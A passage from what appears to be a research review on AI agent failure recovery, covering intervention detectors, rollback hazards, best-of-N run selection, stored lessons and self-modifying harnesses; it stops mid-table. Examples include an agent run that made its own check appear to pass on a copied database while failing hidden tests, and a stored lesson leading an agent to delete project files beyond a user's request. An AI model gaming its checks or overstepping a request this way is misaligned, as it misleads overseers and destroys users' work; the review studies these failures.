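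More detailed feedback can also lower an agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues used a small model to predict failure during a run and trigger a warning, then replaced the standard warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote for the situation. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the change raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved without warnings. The same change lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 37% to 25%, compared with 64% without warnings.

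Other failures involve an ability the agent lacks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. That paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. A reviewer could have told the agents that their results were weak, but they would still have needed better ideas.

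### What rollback can't undo

Rollback restores only what the harness controls, such as files and the agent's context. In the invoice example, the harness can restore the printing code to its state before step 7. But if the agent had emailed the reprinted invoices to customers at step 30, the customers would still have them after the rollback. The agent would then have to make up for the email with another action, such as sending a correction. Software engineers call this a compensating transaction.

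Sometimes the agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that succeed without the agent finding out. For example, an agent asks a payment service to charge $1,200 for a subscription. The service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. To the agent, this looks the same as a request that never reached the service. If the agent resends the request, the customer may pay twice.

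In one experiment, two small Llama models attempted 12 business workflows in pairs of runs, one normal and one with a lost confirmation. They completed 84% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the paired run with the fault succeeded only 47% of the time. Safety depended heavily on how the harness recovered. When it simply resent failed requests up to three times, 53% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

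A standard safeguard is the idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program resends a request, so that the server can recognise the repeat and not carry it out again. On the three workflows whose servers recognised these keys, recovery was 100% with no duplicates. Most of the other servers ignored the keys. Across all 12 workflows, the keys raised recovery from 43% to 53% (95% confidence interval for the improvement, 0 to 24 points).

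On five workflows without protection, the simple retry rule caused a duplicate in all 400 trials, which probably reflects the rule more than the models' judgement. An agent that looked up the account before retrying could avoid the second charge, and Sah and colleagues find that verification makes this kind of fault much safer. They also found the same gap between normal success and recovery in commercial models, so it isn't limited to small ones.

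The timing of the fault also matters. If the connection fails before the server has done anything, a retry causes no duplicates. If it fails partway through a change with several parts, neither simple retries nor keys on individual requests work, because only some of the parts have taken effect.

Rolling an agent back creates a similar hazard, even with a perfect connection. If the harness restores the context from before a payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. The harness therefore needs a log of outside actions that survives the rollback, but a log alone may not be enough. Sah and colleagues tested a recovery method that kept a local record of requests but could not query the server for their outcomes, and it still produced duplicates in 52% of runs.

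### When acting on an alarm pays

A repair method can rescue many failed runs and still lower the overall success rate, if it also interrupts runs that were going well. Let *F* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention and *S* the share that would succeed, so *F* + *S* = 1. The detector flags a share *d* of the failing runs, and intervention rescues a share *r* of those it flags. That turns *F* × *d* × *r* of all runs from failures into successes. The detector also flags a share *a* of the good runs, and needless intervention breaks a share *b* of those, which turns *S* × *a* × *b* of all runs from successes into failures. The change in the success rate is therefore

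gain = *F·d·r* − *S·a·b*.

Vasudev and colleagues published an equivalent formula with two rates instead of four. Their recovery rate corresponds to *d·r* and their disruption rate to *a·b*. Keeping the four rates separate makes it easier to see whether a system needs a better detector or a better response to alarms.

For the fixed-rule checks, the values come from Dubey's 120 runs, in which 57 failed (*F* = 0.475) and the checks caught 96% of the failures. With a recovery rate of 45% and no false alarms, the gain is

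0.475 × 0.96 × 0.45 − 0.525 × 0 × *b* ≈ 0.21,

which is the rise from 52% to 73% already described. The false-alarm rate could really be as high as 4.6%, given only 63 healthy runs. Even then, and even if every false alarm ruined a good run, the gain would be 18 points. On the later set of 120 runs, where the checks caught 93% of 56 failures, the same recovery rate would give a gain of about 20 points.

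Now suppose that a judge checks every step of a 30-step run. With the rates that Dubey measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would wrongly flag about 80% of healthy runs if its errors were independent. Its detection rate over a whole run is unknown, and the most generous assumption is that it catches every failure (*d* = 1). If its alarms were also as useful to the agent as the name of a failed check, the gain on the same tasks would be

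0.475 × 1 × 0.45 − 0.525 × 0.80 × *b* ≈ 0.21 − 0.42*b*.

The judge would help only if its needless interventions broke fewer than about half of the good runs they interrupted. A single check was measured to catch only 55% of failures, and at that rate the limit would fall to 28%.

Few studies have measured *b*. In a pilot by Vasudev and colleagues on ALFWorld's household tasks, interventions broke 56% of the runs that would have succeeded. Some of the runs counted in that 56% rate may have had no intervention, so *b* was at least 56%. If *b* were 56%, the judge would lower success by 2 to 12 points, depending on how many failures it caught. This estimate is rough because the pilot used a different agent and a cruder kind of intervention.

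False alarms matter more as agents improve. If only 10% of runs would fail, the judge that catches everything could gain at most 4.5 points, and it would do net harm if its false alarms broke more than about 6% of the good runs they interrupted. The fixed-rule checks would gain about 4 points if they still raised no false alarms. An intervention that clearly helps a weak agent can therefore harm a better one, even if the detector is equally accurate on both.

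Vasudev and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Their failure predictor was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it raised an alarm, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a general warning. On HotPotQA, where the three agents succeeded between 57% and 70% of the time on their own, no version of the system improved on the agent alone, and MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell by at least 25 points. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

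The interventions were also worse than starting again. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that if the harness had intervened only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, it would have rescued 11% to 18% of them, raising the success rate by 4 to 8 percentage points. Their figures for pairs of independent attempts imply that a fresh attempt would have succeeded on 23% to 31% of those failures. By the same reasoning, a fresh attempt would have failed on about 17% of the tasks where MiniMax had succeeded, whereas the interventions turned at least 40% of its successes into failures.

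Much of the damage was avoidable, because all the HotPotQA regressions that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. The tasks were short, with a limit of 15 actions, and the warnings gave no diagnosis. The losses are therefore a poor guide to how a system like AgentTether would perform on long runs, but they show that an accurate detector can make an agent worse.

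Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without intervention, before switching such a system on. A pilot that size may reveal a disaster like MiniMax's, but it is too small to measure a modest benefit. An agent that fails 10% of the time would produce only about five failures in 50 tasks. At that rate, a developer would need some 950 runs to collect the roughly 95 failures required to estimate a recovery rate near 45% to within 10 percentage points.

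## What does choosing the best of several runs show?

A harness that acts on alarms during a run can spoil work that was going well. Best-of-*N* selection avoids this risk because the verifier only chooses among finished runs. Rahman and colleagues used only this method to test whether Scout improves an agent's results.

### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks five times. It succeeds every time on six tasks and never on one. On the other three, it succeeds four times, three times and once. Since 38 of the 50 runs succeed, picking a run at random for each task would solve 76% of tasks on average, which is the single-attempt floor. An oracle, an imaginary selector that always finds a successful run if there is one, would solve nine of the ten tasks, so the ceiling is 90%.

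The choice of verifier matters only for the three tasks on which some runs succeeded and others failed. Picking a successful run on two of them would give an overall success rate of 80%. Picking one on only one of them would give 70%, which is worse than choosing at random. No verifier could help with the task on which all five runs failed.

### Scout's results

Scout estimates the probability that each run is correct, and the run with the highest probability becomes the answer. Rahman and colleagues report that this raises success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks, 445 runs) and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks, 1,498 runs). On BixBench, with 16 attempts per task, success rises from 50.1% to 53.2%, but this result appears only in the paper's introduction, without a ceiling or the scores of other selectors. The team also generated 16 attempts per task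 on a fourth benchmark, DeepSWE, but reports no score for it.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) originally collected the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench runs to test their own selector. The Terminal-Bench runs are five attempts per task by Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called ForgeCode. The SWE-bench runs come from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Scout's SWE-bench gain is smaller when measured against a random choice among the three models' runs. The 75.6% baseline is the score of Opus 4.6 alone, but a random choice would solve 76.1% of tasks, according to SourcePulse's *llm-as-a-verifier*, a summary of the project's code page. This reduces the gain from 12 tasks to nine or ten, or 1.9 points. Opus 4.5 alone scores 76.8%, so a developer who used only the best of the three models would get within six tasks of Scout's result with a third of the runs.

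The Terminal-Bench figure of 90.2% has a different problem. It falls between the scores for solving 80 of the 89 tasks (89.9%) and 81 (91.0%), so it can't come from a single set of choices. An average over repeated selections could be 90.2% only if some selections solved more than 80 tasks, and 80 is reportedly the most these runs allow. Perhaps the evaluation left out a few tasks, or one of the figures is wrong. If Scout did solve 80, it chose a successful run for every task that had one.

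### How much could be luck?

Perfect selection on Terminal-Bench would be very unlikely by chance. At a success rate of 81.8%, 364 of the 445 runs succeeded and 81 failed. Nine tasks with no successful run would account for 45 of the failures, leaving 36 among the tasks that the agent sometimes solved. A random selector would have the best chance of avoiding all 36 if each were in a different task, and that chance would be only 0.8³⁶, or about one in 3,000.

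The SWE-bench gain is less certain. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fuller paper published in July, reports a similar set of runs with MiniMax M2.5 in place of Opus 4.6. The floor for those runs was 76.1% and the ceiling 84.4%. Given those figures, a random selector's score would have a standard deviation of about four to five tasks. Scout's gain of nine to ten tasks is roughly two standard deviations, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

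Scout's lead over other selectors is harder to establish. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with each selector, apparently on the same runs.

| Selector | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 81.8 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Kwok and colleagues' method | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| Scout | 90.2 | 78.0 |

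On SWE-bench, Scout beats Gemini 3 Flash by three tasks. Even if the two selectors' results differed only on those three, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, and any further differences would raise it. On Terminal-Bench, Scout leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five tasks, so the p-value could be no lower than 0.06.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own systems. It leaves out 16 tasks, which is more than the gap between the best and worst selectors in the table.

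### Had Scout seen the tasks before?

Scout's training data came from the same two benchmarks. If the labelled Terminal-Bench runs cover the same 89 tasks, each task has about 20 labelled runs, most of which were used for training. Rahman and colleagues report removing overlap with the training data only for their 258-run localisation test, not for selection.

Scout may therefore have learned what a sound solution to each Terminal-Bench task looks like. As with PrefixGuard, that would help only with familiar tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute Scout's larger gain on Terminal-Bench to its larger number of terminal training runs, but memorizing the tasks could also explain it. Some of the software training runs also come from SWE-bench Verified, but there are far fewer software runs than terminal runs, and they are spread over four versions of SWE-bench.

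BixBench avoids this problem, since Scout's training included no science runs. The gain there was 3.1 points, even though Scout had 16 attempts to choose from. Without the ceiling, we can't tell how much of the available gain that is, and without the number of tasks, we can't tell how easily chance could produce it.

### A selector with no special training

The Gemini 2.5 Flash row matters because that model is older than the other two Geminis and wasn't trained to choose between runs. On each benchmark, one of the newer Geminis did slightly worse than a random choice. Kwok and colleagues did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash by changing how it gives its scores.

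An ordinary judge gives each run a whole-number score, and on Terminal-Bench it gave both runs in a pair the same score 27% of the time. Kwok and colleagues have the model compare two runs on a 20-level scale, then average the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. They repeat this for three criteria: whether the run meets the specification, whether its output is correct, and whether its logs are free of errors.

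One task shows why the finer scores help. The agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In the failed run, it gave up on the original query twice, then copied the database, added indexes to the copy and ran the original query there. The new query's output matched the copy's, so the run appeared to pass its own check, but it failed the benchmark's hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually spotted the flaw but called it minor. A judge using a five-point scale scored the two runs equally in 88 of 100 trials. With 20 levels and averaging, the successful run scored higher in 77 trials and lower in 23.

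The July paper also covers newer agents. For GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, the floor was 83.1%, the ceiling 92.1% and the selected score 86.5%, so selection captured 38% of the possible gain. On the July set of SWE-bench runs, the selected score was 78.2%, about a quarter of the way from floor to ceiling. With Claude Opus 4.8 on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks using simulated patient records, selection raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. A stronger verifier helped somewhat. When GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned it into scores, they identified the successful run in 81% of comparisons, versus 77.5% for Gemini alone.

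Making more attempts doesn't overcome these errors. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a verifier's false positives, the failed runs it accepts, limit accuracy. Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. Of every 100 attempts, it accepts 18 successful runs and 16 failed ones. If the harness picks among the accepted runs at random, it will pick a successful one about 53% of the time, however many attempts the agent makes. If the verifier accepted only 5% of failed runs, the limit would be about 82%.

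### What the extra runs cost

Scout scores each run separately, so a task with five attempts needs only five readings. Under Kwok and colleagues' July settings, comparing every pair of five runs would take 240 prompts (10 pairs × 3 criteria × 8 repetitions), each containing two full runs. They offer a tournament that skips some comparisons when there are many runs. If Scout's results hold up on new tasks, its lower compute use may be a better reason to use it than its lead in accuracy.

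The agent's runs are usually the larger expense. On Terminal-Bench, selection took 356 more runs than a single attempt at each task and solved seven or eight more tasks, which is nearly 50 extra runs per additional task solved. The figure is about 105 on SWE-bench and about 480 on BixBench. Running the attempts in parallel takes less time but costs the same.

The money spent on repeated runs might do more if it went toward improving the harness. Tensorlake's *ForgeCode* (2026), a company blog post, describes a harness change that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench from 55% to 80.2%. An improvement like that applies to every run and doesn't require extra runs.

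A developer can also select among actions during a single run. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash propose nine actions at each step on Terminal-Bench and used their verifier to choose one, which raised success from 49.8% to 54.3%. The system in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tries to avoid generating alternatives at every step. Its verifier, which is about the same size as Scout, scores the agent's first proposal, and that score determines whether the agent generates others. Unlike choosing among finished runs, selecting actions can keep a mistake out of a run.

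Running an agent several times also increases the chance of harm. If an agent has a 2% chance of doing something harmful in a run, the chance over five runs is about 10%, and discarding four of them afterwards doesn't undo any harm they did. In the invoice example, each of the five attempts could email customers. The usual protection is to give each run a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the files and database. The harness then applies only the chosen run's changes to the originals. This works well for code but is much harder for jobs that involve payments, messages or other people's systems, because the agent would have to hold back every outside action until the verifier had chosen a run.

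### Does finding the mistake help?

Scout's whole-run scores clearly help distinguish successful runs from failed ones, at least on tasks like those it trained on. But Scout could rank five runs perfectly and still misidentify the step where each failed run went wrong.

Rahman and colleagues' results give some reason to treat finding the step and selecting a run as separate skills. On software tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro finds the exact step more than twice as often as Gemini 3 Flash, but it is the worse selector on SWE-bench. On terminal tasks, Flash is slightly better at finding the step, but Pro is the better selector. Two models are too few to establish a general rule.

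A selector may not need to detect mistakes. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes one that uses simple features of each run, such as the number of steps and tool calls and the length of the solution. Its accuracy improved substantially when it also used how much each solution overlapped with the agent's other solutions to the same task. Overlap helps because correct solutions often resemble one another, but it doesn't show where a failed run went wrong.

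A direct test of the step labels would be to train a second Scout on the same runs, with only a verdict on each whole run, and compare how well the two choose among runs on new tasks. If the original did better, the step labels would account for some of its success. Even then, the agent would be unchanged, and the nine Terminal-Bench tasks that Opus 4.6 reportedly failed in all five attempts would remain unsolved.

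## Do stored lessons from failures help on later tasks?

A stored lesson can change how the agent approaches its next task, which choosing among finished runs can't do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, all of which can change while the model's weights stay fixed. People can read, test and delete changes to the scaffold, which is hard to do with changes to weights.

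### From a failed run to a stored lesson

Suppose the accountant reports that the invoice run left wrong totals. That failure can help with next month's payroll program only if the harness first records the run as a failure. Without the accountant's report, the harness would have only the passing tests as evidence. Some memory systems also store methods that worked, so the harness might then save "for one-cent errors, adjust the last digit in the printing code" as good advice.

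A model then has to diagnose the failure. The right diagnosis is that the agent changed how totals are printed after seeing that the stored totals were wrong. If the model attributes the failure to too little testing, it might store the lesson "write more tests of printed totals", which would make the next agent even more confident in the same bad fix.

Even a correct diagnosis can produce a bad lesson. "Don't edit the billing program's printing code" fits this run, but it doesn't help with payroll and would do harm if the printing code had a real fault. "Check the stored value before changing how it is displayed" applies to both programs. The harness must retrieve the lesson when the payroll task begins, even though that task doesn't mention invoices, and the agent must follow it.

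A lesson can be stored as a sentence, but also in a graph or as a rule. The system in *Learning from Failures* (2026) keeps a graph that links errors to their causes and possible repairs, and related tasks share tools and repair strategies. A developer could also turn a lesson into a rule that prevents the harness from ending a billing run if it fails the line-item check described earlier. The rule works even if the agent ignores advice, but a wrong rule affects every run.

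### Do agents avoid a mistake they have seen before?

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,821 recorded runs from six kinds of task, including text adventures (Jericho), household chores (ALFWorld) and grid navigation (BabyAI). Two language models labelled the mistakes, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the important ones.

In each test, the agent first processes a recorded run containing a certain kind of mistake, along with up to nine recordings that don't contain it. It then takes over a recorded run just before the same kind of mistake occurred. This run may be the one with the mistake that it already processed, another attempt at the same task, or an attempt at a different task in the same environment, such as another text adventure. The avoidance rate is the share of tests in which the agent doesn't make the mistake.

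The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, in percent. The first column of figures is an unweighted average over the six kinds of task.

| Method | What it keeps | Avoidance, average | ALFWorld: progress | BabyAI: avoidance | BabyAI: tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 35 | 51 | 24 | 5 |
| AutoSkill | Written skills | 36 | 53 | 30 | 7 |
| Reflexion | Self-critiques | 37 | 51 | 25 | 13 |
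| RAG | Past runs, found by similarity | 40 | 54 | 41 | 9 |
| ReMem | Memories that the agent reviews and consolidates | 40 | 55 | 15 | 34 |
| MemRL | Past runs, chosen by their estimated value | 41 | 57 | 32 | 6 |
| EvoTest | Memories and a rewritten prompt | 41 | 52 | 28 | 10 |

Memory usually helps, but even the best methods raise average avoidance by only about six percentage points. GPT-4.1 gained more on ALFWorld, where MemRL raised its progress from 49% to 65% and its avoidance from 19% to 36%. On Jericho, no method improved GPT-4.1's avoidance by more than one percentage point.

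On BabyAI, ReMem won by far the most tasks but had the lowest avoidance rate, so avoiding an old mistake isn't the same as succeeding. The avoidance measure is also imperfect. The program that decides whether the agent repeated the mistake was right in 82% of the cases where a human and Claude agreed on the answer.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues separately tested whether the models understood the original failures. Both models recognised that a run could be improved about 94% of the time, but this test was too easy because every recording contained a failure and the Jericho prompt included the agent's score and the maximum score. Each model also located the mistake and explained it correctly for fewer than 30% of recordings.

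When a mistake was confined to a single step, agents were more likely to avoid repeating it if the model had located and diagnosed it correctly (48.5% of tests, compared with 37.3% of the others). Locating the mistake wasn't enough, since the published counts imply that agents avoided a repeat only about 21% of the time when the model found the right steps but misdiagnosed them, compared with about 40% when it didn't find the right steps at all.

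That is a reason to be cautious about giving an agent Scout's step labels without a reliable explanation. However, these figures pool tasks with very different avoidance rates. On ALFWorld, for example, mistakes are fairly easy to locate but agents often repeat them, which could explain some of the difference.

It is less clear whether lessons last. Huang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as unrelated runs accumulate. On Jericho, EvoTest's avoidance rate on the same recording fell from 48% immediately after the lesson to 17% after nine unrelated runs, while ReMem's barely changed, from 37% to 36%. But the rate for the agent with no memory also fell, from 23% to 8%, so the later tests were probably harder. The percentages also suggest that each later figure may rest on only about a dozen tests.

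### Comparing a failed run with an expert's

If a harness has an expert's solution to the same task, it can find what went wrong by comparing the two runs instead of asking a model. *Experience Memory Graph* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) turns failed runs and successful expert runs into graphs of decisions, then matches them. It stores the matching parts as reusable workflows and the differences as corrections, such as adding, deleting or replacing an action after a given observation. In the invoice example, the graphs would match until the agent saw the wrong stored totals, and the correction would be to replace "edit the printing code" with "edit the calculation".

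The expert runs therefore serve as the ground truth. Comparing against them can still produce a wrong correction, because two runs may differ without either being wrong. For example, if the expert happened to read the files in a different order, the comparison would produce an unnecessary correction.

On a later task, the agent retrieves relevant workflows and corrections and makes a single attempt. Wang, Fang and colleagues report higher success rates and rewards than reflection methods on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Their abstract gives no figures and doesn't specify how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks or how long the gains last. A comparison with a memory built only from the expert runs would help show whether the agent is learning mainly from the experts' solutions rather than its own failures, as it may be.

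### Rewriting the harness

A change to the harness's code takes effect on every run, so unlike a stored lesson, it doesn't have to be retrieved at the right moment. In *Learning from Failure*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the harness code for OpenCUA-72B, an open model that operates a computer by looking at the screen. A language model diagnosed kinds of failure from past runs, proposed remedies that needed no training, and wrote code patches, which people checked lightly. The success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 42.3% to 48.9%.

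The abstract doesn't specify how the team identified the failed runs or whether those runs came from the tasks used to measure the gain. If they did, some patches may fit only those tasks. The starting score is also a little low. *OpenCUA*, which introduced the model, reports 45.0% on the Verified version of OSWorld, which would reduce the gain from 6.6 points to 3.9. The two scores may come from different versions of the benchmark. Patches persist, but an update to the model or the desktop programs could make them obsolete.

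Other systems rewrite their own code over many rounds. HyperAgents has one agent that solves tasks and another that edits the code of both. It tests each new version on a benchmark and usually builds on the better ones. Because the tests are expensive, *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added an Improvement Dynamics Model (IDM), a program that uses a language model to forecast how a proposed edit will affect each task.

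If an edit's forecast score is below the current version's, the editing agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise. The system then tests the edit whatever the forecast. One edit introduced a syntax error, and the IDM gave an 88% chance that runs would not finish. The editing agent repaired the error, and the new version solved 11 tasks. The IDM's own code also changes, but only when the new code makes better forecasts on later edits.

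Xie and colleagues tested the resulting agents on 166 programming tasks not used in the editing. The starting agent solved 16.3%. The median gain over five runs was 5.4 points for HyperAgents and 13.3 points for the system with the IDM. The benchmark's tests identified the failures, so the system didn't depend on a fallible detector. An IDM developed on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards also helped in a new field, grading mathematics. It raised median accuracy on unseen tasks by 4 points compared with a fresh IDM.

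The forecasts may explain only part of the programming result. Full runs with the IDM used 170 million tokens on average, compared with 49 million for HyperAgents. On a measure that rewards finding good agents early, the IDM's lead was 46% when both systems ran for 40 rounds and 11% when they used the same number of tokens.

Asking the editing agent to reconsider every draft, without showing it a forecast, also had a large effect. The resulting versions solved an average of 29.3% of ten screening tasks, compared with 29.5% with the IDM and 17.0% for HyperAgents. Showing the agent a forecast for every draft raised the average to 36.5%, which suggests that forecasts help. But on the main measure, the confidence intervals for the IDM's advantage over reconsideration alone included zero.

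### Does the failure guide the change?

A system that tests many edits and keeps the best can improve even if it learns nothing from the failures that prompted them. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) looks for evidence of this in the public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system on which HyperAgents is based. For most edits, a model reads the record of one randomly chosen failed task and proposes a general improvement, which a coding agent carries out. If the failure guides the edit, the new version should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed.

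Across 145 edits, the new versions solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The analysis would probably have detected an 8-point advantage but could have missed a smaller one. In the main run, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Rong He also simulated a system whose edits did not help on average. Its best agent reached a median score of 51% through selection alone, close to the real system's 50%.

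The edits may still have been useful, because an edit that fixed a cause common to every failure would help all the failed tasks equally and show no advantage on the chosen task.

In a controlled experiment, Rong He used the same target failure and editor throughout and changed only the feedback. Qwen3-4B repaired the target failure 20 percentage points more often when the feedback showed that failure than when it showed another of the same kind. Phi-4-mini's 7-point increase was not significant. Repairing the target often did not improve results on unseen questions. Those results improved mainly when many failures had a single cause that an edit could remove, such as a wrong rule planted in the agent's instructions.

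Feedback can be relevant but inaccurate, and the evidence is mixed on how much accuracy matters. Rong He cites a study by Melcer and colleagues in which prompt optimisation worked about as well with deliberately wrong feedback. But *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Dixit and colleagues in which stalled ALFWorld agents stored confident misreadings of their task and kept acting on them. When failure signals extracted by a program replaced the agents' own diagnoses, mentions of the correct object rose from 0% to 86%, though an agent can mention the right object without completing the task.

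Ye and colleagues had a coding agent retry 181 failed bug repairs with different information about the failed attempts. A plain retry fixed 29.8%. Adding the transcript, a written lesson, extracted test results, or both the lesson and the results raised the fix rate by 5.5 to 9.9 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised (1.7 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7 worse to 4.9 better). Written lessons may be more useful across tasks, where a full transcript would contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

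*CUADebug* (2026) compares reruns of computer-use tasks guided by the agent's own diagnosis, a separate model's diagnosis or a human's. The conditions also differed in where the agent restarted and how the prompt presented the diagnosis, so the results can't isolate the effect of how accurate the diagnosis was. None of these studies ran the cleaner experiment, which would use the same failed runs and memory method throughout, supply human step labels, Scout's labels or random steps, and then measure success on new tasks.

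### False lessons and narrow lessons

The main objection to stored lessons is that bad ones accumulate. Suppose a harness stores one lesson for every failed run, and 30% of the lessons rest on a fully correct diagnosis, the upper limit of what Huang, Cheng and colleagues found. If an agent retrieves five lessons at random, all five will rest on fully correct diagnoses only about 0.2% of the time. This overstates the harm, because lessons from partly wrong diagnoses can still be useful, but it shows why storing more lessons doesn't necessarily make the memory more useful.

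False alarms make the problem worse. By the earlier calculation, if an agent succeeded 90% of the time and every PrefixGuard alarm produced a lesson, more than half of the lessons would come from runs that were going to succeed. A false lesson to avoid an action can also last indefinitely, because an agent that follows it never tries the action and so never sees evidence against the lesson.

A true lesson can hurt later performance if it is too narrow. On Jericho, when the recorded failure came from a different game and no unrelated runs followed it, all six memory methods scored lower (17.6% to 23.0%) than the agent without memory (23.9%). AutoSkill had the highest avoidance rate and the lowest score. One lesson from a detective game was to go north from the chief's office, which is useless in other games. A better lesson from the same game was to examine any object that a character hands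 over. The harm shrank when the agents had seen more varied runs.

Small differences in a hint's wording can change which action an agent favours. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes two hints for a household decision in which the agent should go to a desk. Without a hint, the agent gave "go to" a probability of 83.5%. A hint that presented going to the desk as the next action raised that probability, but a similar hint that presented it as already done led the agent to favour looking around.

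### Testing lessons before reuse

A developer can test a lesson by running the agent with and without it. In an example from *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a stored note equates routine cleanup with emptying the whole workspace. When a user later asks the agent to remove only temporary files, the note leads it to delete project files as well. The paper's system restores the state just before the agent would read a lesson, then runs the task once with the original lesson and once with a version stripped of its instructions. It uses the results to train a model that predicts which lessons are risky. When the harness retrieves a risky lesson, a language model rewrites it and the system checks it again.

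However, one pair of runs is weak evidence. If the agent solves a task half the time regardless of what it reads, a quarter of pairs will show failure with the original lesson and success without it by chance. Repeating the pairs reduces this error but requires more runs. Chen, Pan and colleagues allow for such repeats.

*EvoGraph-Mem* (2026) presents a check that takes less compute. After each task, a language model decides whether to keep, revise or archive each lesson the agent retrieved. The harness keeps archived lessons as a record but no longer retrieves them. However, the model must diagnose whether each lesson helped, and this second diagnosis can be wrong in the same ways as the first.

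When the environment gives clear feedback, a fixed procedure can correct an agent's knowledge. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, found that language models often failed to correct false knowledge about the game even after feedback. Their agent therefore revises its knowledge with an algorithm, which uses past successes to correct which items depend on which, and past failures to correct which actions work.

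The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes Self-Harness, which groups recurring failures, proposes a small code change for each group, and keeps only changes that pass regression tests (checks that old abilities still work). In *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of high-performance computers, the software proposes repairs, but human experts decide which lessons to keep. Expert review is slower, but an expert could reject the lesson about printing more tests before it reached the payroll program.

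Verifying stored experience appears to help, though the measured gains are small. Ye and colleagues report that in earlier work on coding agents, existing memory systems rarely beat having no memory, but verified experience improved four of five models by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

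## Does training on located mistakes make a better agent?

Unlike storing lessons, training changes the model itself, which can affect everything else the agent does. Rahman and colleagues propose Scout as a source of training rewards. They argue that a verifier that accurately locates where a run went wrong could credit the sound steps and penalise the mistaken one. However, they report no agent trained with Scout. The nearest evidence comes from agents trained on other step-level signals.

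### Sharing out the credit

Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to the final result. A single outcome reward can't do this, because a failed database check counts equally against all 40 steps of the invoice run.

Over many runs, training on outcome rewards can still discourage the bad edit. Suppose the agent attempts the task eight times, succeeds four times, and always starts by listing the files. Training on the four successes makes listing the files more likely, and training on the four failures makes it less likely, so the effects cancel. If the edit to the printing code appears only in failed attempts, training only makes it less likely. But longer runs contain more unrelated actions that training rewards or punishes by accident, and those accidental effects take more attempts to cancel.

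An agent learns nothing about a task from outcome rewards if every attempt ends the same way. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. In the first round of training in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

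GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train Scout, is also common for training agents. It gives every step of run *i* the same advantage, which is positive if training should make the steps more likely and negative if it should make them less likely:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the run's outcome reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from all the attempts at the same task. Fan and colleagues add a credit *c* for each step *k*, multiplied by a weight *w*:

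*A*ᵢₖ = *A*ᵢ + *w* × *c*ᵢₖ, where *c*ᵢₖ = (*p*ᵢₖ − *μ*) / *σ*

The step's score is *p*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. If *σ* is below 0.1, the divisor is 0.1 instead, so that trivial differences don't become large credits.

Suppose the agent makes two short attempts at the invoice task. In one, it edits the calculation and tests the database, and succeeds. In the other, it edits the printing code and tests the printed totals, and fails. A scorer gives 0.8 to every sound step and 0.1 to the bad edit and the useless test. With *w* = 1, the advantages are:

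| Step | Successful run: outcome only | Successful run: with step credit | Failed run: outcome only | Failed run: with step credit |
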